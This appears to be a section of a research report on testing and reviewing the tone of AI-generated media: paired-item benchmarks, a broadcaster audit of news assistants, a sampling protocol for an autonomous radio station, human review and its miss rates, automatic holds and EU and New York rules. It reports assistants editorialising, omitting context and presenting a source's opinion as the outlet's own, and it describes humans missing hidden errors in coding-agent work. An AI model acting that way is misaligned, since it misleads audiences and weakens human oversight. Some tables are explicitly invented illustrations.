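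Which of these measures matters depends on the job. An agent that chooses between two songs needs only the ranking, while a system that decides whether to broadcast a link also needs a limit. Limits are fragile, as Barrios and Barrios found when they tried one that required no labelled examples and flagged every case scoring above the average of its batch. It worked well when half the scenes were unsafe, but when all of them were, the average rose and a combination of two models caught only about half of them. A station that compared each link with the day's average would likewise be most tolerant on the days with the worst links.

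In VSCBench, a benchmark with three safe and three unsafe pictures for every request, judging each picture against the average of the six for its request was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than using shuffled groups of six. This suggests having a model rate several possible songs for one news item together. The method assumes the group contains both good and bad choices, so it would probably reject some songs even if all were suitable.

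### Longer conversations, sound and taste

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to multi-turn conversations. Its 30,080 samples include safe and unsafe versions of the same scene, as well as text-only counterparts. The benchmark is closer to the problem of advertising in a chatbot, where a later message can make an earlier item unsuitable. *MCBench* (2026) covers models that process pictures, audio and speech together.

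These benchmarks all measure danger or hate, and none tests whether a soundtrack, a slogan or a presenter's voice suits the mood of its surroundings. A model could get a perfect score on every one and still approve the "Timber" broadcast, which endangered nobody. Only their method, keeping one element fixed while varying another, can be reused to test tone. A tester could set different music, at the same volume and length, to the same footage of a flooded street, or have the same bulletin read first in a sober voice and then in a bright one.

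### What journalists found in AI answers

Paired tests measure what a system does with chosen material, but finding out how often it fails in use requires sampling its actual output. Dungee (2026) notes in *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* that researchers have paid little attention to evaluation methods despite the large literature on AI in newsrooms.

The best model for such an audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For this study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They worked in 14 languages and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

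The journalists used five shared criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or marked it "don't know". They received written and video briefings with examples distinguishing "some" from "significant", and judged each answer by the facts on the day it appeared. Project teams then checked every significant issue.

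Evaluators found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, most often with sourcing. The results on context and editorialising are more relevant to tone.

| Criterion | What counted as a fault | Answers with significant issues | Worst assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A non-expert would lack information or viewpoints needed to understand the answer | 14% | Copilot, 23% |
| Editorialising | The answer added a judgement that readers could attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to its content | Gemini, 11% |

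Some of these faults affected tone. Copilot called the spread of bird flu "worrying" but did not explain how people catch it or how likely they are to do so. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF objected that this caused anxiety without helping anyone understand the risk. When asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot left out the death of a diver who had been preparing the operation. Journalists at the Swedish broadcaster SVT linked Copilot's poor results on context to its short answers, and Apple's ten-word summaries lost context for a similar reason.

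The audit also found a failure of tone. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a satirical programme as if it were evidence. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists "inappropriate tone" as a separate type of failure. But the journalists' form had only a space for comments and no question about tone, so nobody can calculate how common such failures were.

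The share of answers with significant context problems ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. The EBU warns against using such differences to compare countries, partly because journalists may have applied the criteria differently. An audit of tone should therefore have several panels rate some of the same items. Clearer instructions also help. When experts classified sources for *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI answers about the news, their agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after a revision of the guidelines, where 1 is perfect. NewsBench refreshes about 500 prompts a month, but it scores sources, factuality and neutrality, not tone.

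The broadcasters' figures describe assistants from the spring of 2025, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them in July 2026. The audit also asked every question in a new conversation, so it could not detect a bad sequence or a habit that develops over several days. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) comes closer to continuous observation. It tested factual accuracy on 14 consecutive days, using fresh questions from BBC news services in six languages.

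### A protocol for a channel that runs itself

For an autonomous radio station, the natural unit to test is a pairing of two consecutive items, including anything the presenter says between them. Auditors should record all the output and draw runs of perhaps ten consecutive pairings at random times. Raters would then hear what led up to each of the presenter's remarks, and would notice when a slogan that was harmless at first becomes grotesque through repetition. The sample has to cover weeks, because Gemini's station was inoffensive for its first four days.

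The auditors should sample extra days with disasters, since such days are rare and offer more chances to fail. They should define such a day in advance, for instance as one when the national broadcaster interrupts its schedule, and choose the days without looking at the station's output. Ordinary days still matter, because an agent can mention a historical disaster on any day. The following numbers are invented.

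| | Ordinary days | Disaster days |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the year | 345 | 20 |
| Pairings rated | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Failures found | 6 | 60 |
| Failures per thousand pairings | 2 | 20 |

Pooling the two samples would give 66 failures in 6,000 pairings, or 11 per thousand, which greatly exaggerates the yearly rate. Weighting by the number of days, and assuming the same number of pairings each day, gives

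(345 × 2 + 20 × 20) / 365 ≈ 3 per thousand.

The auditors should publish all three rates. A listener choosing a station for the year may care about the rate of 3, but the rate of 20 applies when something terrible has happened.

Two panels should rate the pairings, one from the general audience and one from people connected to the events, such as families from the affected region. A pairing might count as a failure for the general audience if at least eight in ten of its raters reject it, with the second panel's rejection rate reported separately. Hearing possible jokes about their loss could distress bereaved raters, so they need a clear warning, payment, and the freedom to stop at any point. An audit should also wait until the first days after a disaster have passed, and then use recordings.

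To find out whether the agent is worse than people, the auditors could give experienced human editors the same news, songs and deadlines. The same synthetic voice should read both sets of links, so that raters don't know who wrote which. Otherwise some raters may forgive a joke because a machine made it, as readers of the "Timber" anecdote seem to have done.

Comparing the agent's failure rate with people's requires a large sample. If people fail twice per thousand pairings and the agent four times, auditors need about 11,700 pairings from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than a month of continuous radio with four-minute songs. On disaster days, if the rates are 20 and 40 per thousand, about 1,140 pairings from each would be enough.

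Both figures hold only if pairings are independent, but one bad joke makes another more likely in the same run. With ten pairings per run and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. An LLM judge could reduce the work by picking out suspicious pairings for people to rate, provided they also rate a random sample of those it passes.

A small audit that finds no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If a station has no failures in 1,000 independent pairings, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per thousand, because the upper end of a 95% interval with no failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairings.

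Personalised feeds are harder to audit because each user sees a different sequence of items. Auditors would have to sample whole sessions from consenting users and also ask them about the pairings, since only those users would know, for example, that a photograph shows a former partner.

### Why incident databases cannot supply the rate

The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm involving AI. It lists Microsoft's poll about Lilie James as incident 612, with 17 reports, including ReadWrite's *The Guardian criticizes Microsoft over insensitive AI-generated poll* (2023). The number of reports measures how much attention the poll received. The entry does not give the number of readers who saw the poll or the number of other polls that Microsoft placed beside reports of deaths. The OECD monitor's entry on Google's BAFTA alert classifies the harm as psychological and reputational,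 among other things, but does not give the number of alerts sent.

A rate requires a count of failures and a count of pairings, and a database built from news coverage has neither. The expected number of incidents it records is

pairings × failure rate × chance that a failure makes the news.

Two invented platforms show how misleading this number can be.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
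| Pairings in a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failures per thousand pairings | 4 | 1 |
| Failures | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a failure makes the news | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Incidents in the database | 2 | 10 |

Platform B appears in the database five times as often because it is larger and better known, even though each of its pairings is a quarter as likely to fail. The chance of coverage also changes over time, so a rise or fall in recorded incidents may reflect a change in journalists' interest in AI. Failures that only one person sees, such as a painful photograph in a private feed, hardly ever enter the database.

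The databases are more useful as a source of test material. A tester could place the question from Microsoft's poll about the cause of death beside the Guardian's report and beside a guide to an episode of a detective series, then do the same with a harmless poll about favourite detectives. A poll generator's checker should reject the question about the cause of death beside the report of a real death and allow it beside the guide to a fictional one.

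## Editorial review and automatic holds

Tests can show how often a system fails, but only a check before publication can stop a particular failure from reaching an audience. A person or separate software can do this check, which is called pre-publication review. Software can also place an item on hold until somebody approves it or another item replaces it.

### What an editor does

German radio stations dropped "Perfekte Welle" after the 2004 tsunami, a decision that a filter that checks each item in isolation could not have made. The song had not changed, so a filter that accepted it in the summer would have accepted it again in December. The programmers knew about the tsunami and could imagine how the song would sound to someone who had lost family in it. They could also see what would air before and after the song, and they were free to leave it out.

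Microsoft once employed people to make such decisions for MSN, its news portal. Tobitt (2020) reported in *27 jobs lost at PA as Microsoft cancels contract to use AI* that journalists at the British news agency PA Media chose the stories to highlight, wrote headlines, picked photographs and decided where each story went on the page. They worked under stricter rules than most newspapers because their page opened whenever somebody started Microsoft's Edge browser. One of them explained that the team could not use pictures of terrorists or crime scenes because a five-year-old, or an adult with no interest in the news, might open the page. The same pictures might have been acceptable on a newspaper's site, whose readers had chosen to visit it.

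### How the check went missing

In May 2020, Microsoft told the 27 PA journalists that it was ending the contract in favour of full automation. It also let go about 50 contractors in the United States, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to replace journalists with AI*. The British team had already tried the software on less popular sections, such as property and cars, where it sometimes chose unsuitable stories. Soon after the cuts, the software confused two mixed-race singers from the band Little Mix when choosing a photograph. Microsoft made further cuts in July. A former employee said in IOL's *Microsoft jettisons MSN jobs moving further away from human editors* that the remaining staff watched the homepage mainly to prevent similar mistakes.

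Neowin's *The Guardian battles controversy over offensive AI-backed poll, blames Microsoft for it* links these cuts to the 2023 poll about Lilie James's death. The link is plausible but unproven, because the PA team had arranged other publishers' stories and nobody knows whether Microsoft would have asked such a team to approve every poll on an article page.

KFC had a review process, but by its own account staff did not follow it before the Kristallnacht message went out. They could skip it only because the software did not require approval to send a message. A safer system would hold every message until a named person released it.

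Review can also fail to stop an inappropriate article. Microsoft said that its travel article about the Ottawa Food Bank had gone through human review. According to HKCERT's *Microsoft AI suggests food bank as a cannot miss tourist spot* (2023), the Insider journalist Nathan McAlone doubted this because Microsoft Travel had published several other articles with nonsensical passages.

The Washington Post released AI-generated podcasts in December 2025 after most of the scripts had failed its internal tests. In *‘Iterate through’*, Tani (2025) reported for Semafor that between 68% and 84% of scripts fell short of the paper's standard for publication in three rounds of tests. The testers had instructions to fail any doubtful script, so these figures probably overstate the problem. But the internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much. The product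 team still recommended a release, with a label warning of possible errors. A spokesperson replied that the podcasts were a test version and that companies normally develop digital products this way. Most of the reported faults concerned accuracy, but staff also said that the tool sometimes presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

### How well people check when errors are rare

Even a careful reviewer may miss a fault that rarely occurs. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that clinicians also missed cancers that made up 1% of apparently real cases, although clinicians found the same cancers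 when cancers made up half of a test set.

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they have not yet looked at. Studies have found mixed results on whether having two people search each image helps.

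Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays that were known to contain one and gave feedback after each. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted displays contained it. A publisher could plant known failures among the items its editors review, but planted luggage advertisements might not help an editor notice a different kind of failure, such as a pun about a cyclone. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second screener achieved.

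These people were looking for shapes, and a joke about the dead may be harder to overlook than a T. A closer parallel is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people were given programming tasks and judged the finished work of a coding agent. The agent sometimes made a mistake that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Errors were common in this experiment, with two-thirds of the tasks containing one.

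A failure that the checks reveal may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and detection rates over the whole experiment were about the same before and after a revealed failure. The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the mistake. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. An employer who wants to know whether review has become a formality should therefore look at how long approvals take rather than ask reviewers how confident they are.

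*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reliable systems make human review worse, because people who rarely need to step in lose track of what is happening. A radio editor who has approved an agent's harmless links between items for three weeks may be poorly prepared to catch an inappropriate one about the Bhola cyclone.

### One million pairings a day

The rarity of failures also produces an enormous number of false alarms. Suppose that a platform creates one million pairings a day, such as a story with a poll or an advertisement, and that 100 of them are grossly wrong. A detector catches 95% of the bad pairings and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It then

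- finds 0.95 × 100 = 95 failures and misses 5
- holds 0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 19,998 harmless pairings.

Editors receive 20,093 pairings a day, of which only about 1 in 212 is a real failure. At ten seconds each, checking them takes 56 hours, or eight people working seven hours each. Checking all one million pairings would take nearly 400 people.

Limiting automation on sensitive subjects changes these figures greatly. Suppose that 50,000 of the pairings involve a story about death, violence or disaster, and that these include 80 of the 100 failures. The table compares five designs. Its last column assumes that editors miss 30% of failures when failures are very rare and 16% when they make up nearly a tenth of what editors see, the same rates at which people missed targets in the laboratory.

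| Design | Pairings to check | Hours of work | Harmless pairings lost | Failures published if editors miss none | Failures published at laboratory miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors check everything | 1,000,000 | 2,778 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Editors check whatever the detector flags | 20,093 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 34 |
| The same, but only on sensitive subjects | 1,074 | 3 | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| Software removes every flagged addition | 0 | 0 | 19,998 | 5 | 5 |
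| No automatic additions on sensitive subjects | 0 | 0 | 49,920 | 20 | 20 |

At laboratory miss rates, having editors check flagged pairings only on sensitive subjects, rather than on every subject, cuts their work by 95% and lets through only two more failures a day. About 1 in 14 of the pairings they see would then be a real failure, which should also help them stay alert. Checking every subject would be worthwhile if editors never made mistakes.

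The platform could ban automatic additions on sensitive subjects and still run the detector on everything else. Editors would then receive about 19,000 pairings, of which one in every thousand would be a real failure, because the ban would have removed most of the failures but hardly any of the false alarms.

Automatically removing every flagged addition is second only to having perfect editors, because people who check flagged items will sometimes release a bad one. However, this depends on a detector that catches 95% of bad additions, and LLM judges have not been shown to do this for tone. False alarms would probably also be more common on grim stories than the table assumes. Someone must also decide which stories are sensitive, but that takes only one decision per story, and a newspaper's editors have already read their own stories.

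The platform would struggle to find out how many failures it had missed. With 5 failures among about 980,000 approved pairings, a random check would find one for every 196,000 pairings examined. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the same problem for illegal or forbidden posts, where even a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires very large samples. *RAVEN* (2025), a paper on software that reviews video advertisements, describes a service where people check random samples of published advertisements and rule on advertisers' appeals. Appeals reveal only wrongly rejected advertisements, since no advertiser appeals against an approval. A platform learns about wrongful approvals mainly from its audience, so it needs staff who read complaints within minutes.

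### A second model that sees the combination

A second model could check the finished combination before any person does. To catch problems that a filter for single items would miss, it would need both items in the order the audience will encounter them, a description of the audience, and the day's news.

If a second model examined the 20,093 held pairings, with the same error rates as the first and independent mistakes, it would send editors 90 real failures and about 400 harmless pairings. Editors would have fewer than 500 pairings to check, but ten failures would reach the public instead of five. However, the study of everyday norms found that models tend to make similar mistakes, so the second would probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

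Companies have described similar arrangements for other kinds of content. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) suggests using a language model to remove obviously harmless items from a queue, send urgent ones directly for action, or call in another person when the model's label differs from the reviewer's. The last option suits questions of taste, because such a disagreement may mean the item will divide the audience too. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) describes a system that selects suspicious images with software that needs less computing power, labels them with a language model, and copies the labels to similar images. Copying labels would be risky for tone, since two nearly identical boot advertisements may need different decisions when they appear beside different stories.

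A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how much work it leaves for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at flagging its doubtful answers. A publisher choosing between two models should therefore measure how many failures each puts near the top of the editors' queue.

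### Neutral fallbacks and emergency stops

A hold works only if the software has a neutral fallback to use when it has no approved alternative. This could be a plain instrumental, an article without a poll, or an empty advertising space. Designers have to build in the fallback from the start, and KFC's software and Andon Labs' loop both seem to have lacked one.

The fallback should take little away from the audience. The audience won't miss a poll, so a publisher can drop thousands of harmless ones to avoid a single cruel one. They would miss a news report, so if software flags a joke as possibly unsuitable for a report, it should remove the joke and keep the report. The fallback also has to be simpler than the item it replaces. If a model writes a new, tactful linking line each time it drops a joke, that line needs checking too.

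An emergency stop switches off a whole class of automatic additions after a disaster. Mediacorp's crisis procedure does this for advertisements and, according to Marketing-Interactive, stays active for as long as the broadcaster thinks necessary. It did not prevent the first bad placements after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019. One of Mediacorp's sites showed an advertisement urging readers to "get the insurance your ride deserves". The Straits Times, owned by another company, carried one for a second insurer that apparently did not know where its advertisement was running.

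An emergency stop would be faster if it did not need a manager's approval. For example, a news agency's alert about many deaths could immediately pause jokes, celebratory animations and automatic playlists until a person restarted them. A false alarm would only make the output dull for an hour. But such a stop would not have helped in two of the worst cases, because Lilie James's death was a single killing and Gemini brought up the Bhola cyclone on an ordinary day, 55 years after it happened. Both cases needed a check on whether the combined material belonged together.

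No published trial seems to have tested fallbacks or emergency stops. The case for them rests on reasoning and on the incidents they might have prevented, so a broadcaster that adopts one should record how often it activates and what it replaces.

### What the European rules count as review

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

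The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain what kind of review qualifies a text for the exemption. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance of the text, and the review must at least include fact-checking. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

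Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and only for systems already on the market.

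Most failures of tone described so far would probably fall outside the rule. The guidelines exclude ordinary advertising, which would include KFC's message, and short texts that communicate hardly any knowledge, opinion or fact, which might well include Microsoft's poll. They also exclude a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, so Apple's summaries on a person's own phone may be exempt. Gemini's script informed people about a real disaster, but it is unclear whether a rule about published text applies to words that listeners only hear.

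Even where the rule applies, a publisher can comply without considering tone. A reviewer could confirm the date, wind speed and death toll of the Bhola cyclone and still approve the joke that followed. An unreviewed article with a label would also be legal. The rule may still help indirectly, because someone who examines the substance of a text is likely to notice if it is cruel.

A voluntary code of practice accompanying the law commits signatories to a policy for human review before publication but lets media companies rely on their existing procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Practice also varies outside Europe. Tani reports that most large news organisations use AI mainly behind the scenes, and that people edit the stories that Business Insider's AI tool produces.

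An early form of New York's FAIR News Act, as described by the New York State Senate, would have required an employee with editorial control to review all AI-created news before publication. The version that passed in June 2026 is mainly about transparency. According to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, it requires disclaimers on content that AI has substantially or wholly generated, and it went to Governor Kathy Hochul for signature.

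### The case against checking everything

The most obvious objection to universal review is its cost. A national newspaper can afford to have someone read every AI-written article, but a small radio station may broadcast at night only because it doesn't need staff there. Requiring an editor to review every link could close the station, and its listeners might reasonably prefer an occasional tasteless joke to no broadcast at all.

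Delay can do more harm than a clumsy tone. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-written storm warning from a weather service. If the warning is correct, people should get it at once, even if it has too many exclamation marks. Fixed wording approved in advance would avoid most of the risk without delaying the message.

For private material, human review may do more harm than the mistakes it is meant to catch. A reviewer of Apple's message summaries would have to read about other people's break-ups and medical news. Very few users would accept that for a kinder summary, so any check has to run on the phone.

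Review can also suppress serious news. An editor who is blamed for every offensive item but never for an omitted story will learn to reject anything about death. The audience would then hear less about wars and disasters, or hear about them in the vague terms that GPT's station used for the killing of Renee Good. Employers could reduce this pressure by recording wrongly rejected items as well as failures, and by requiring editors to give a reason when they hold a report itself rather than just the material accompanying it.

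In Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, a critic named Rottman objects that the bill would let a court halt the publication of unlabelled material, a power that officials could use for political censorship. Rottman's objection is to court-enforced labelling, but it would apply more strongly to a legal standard of good taste, because a government that could punish a broadcaster for an unsuitable tone could also punish one for reporting a disaster too bluntly.
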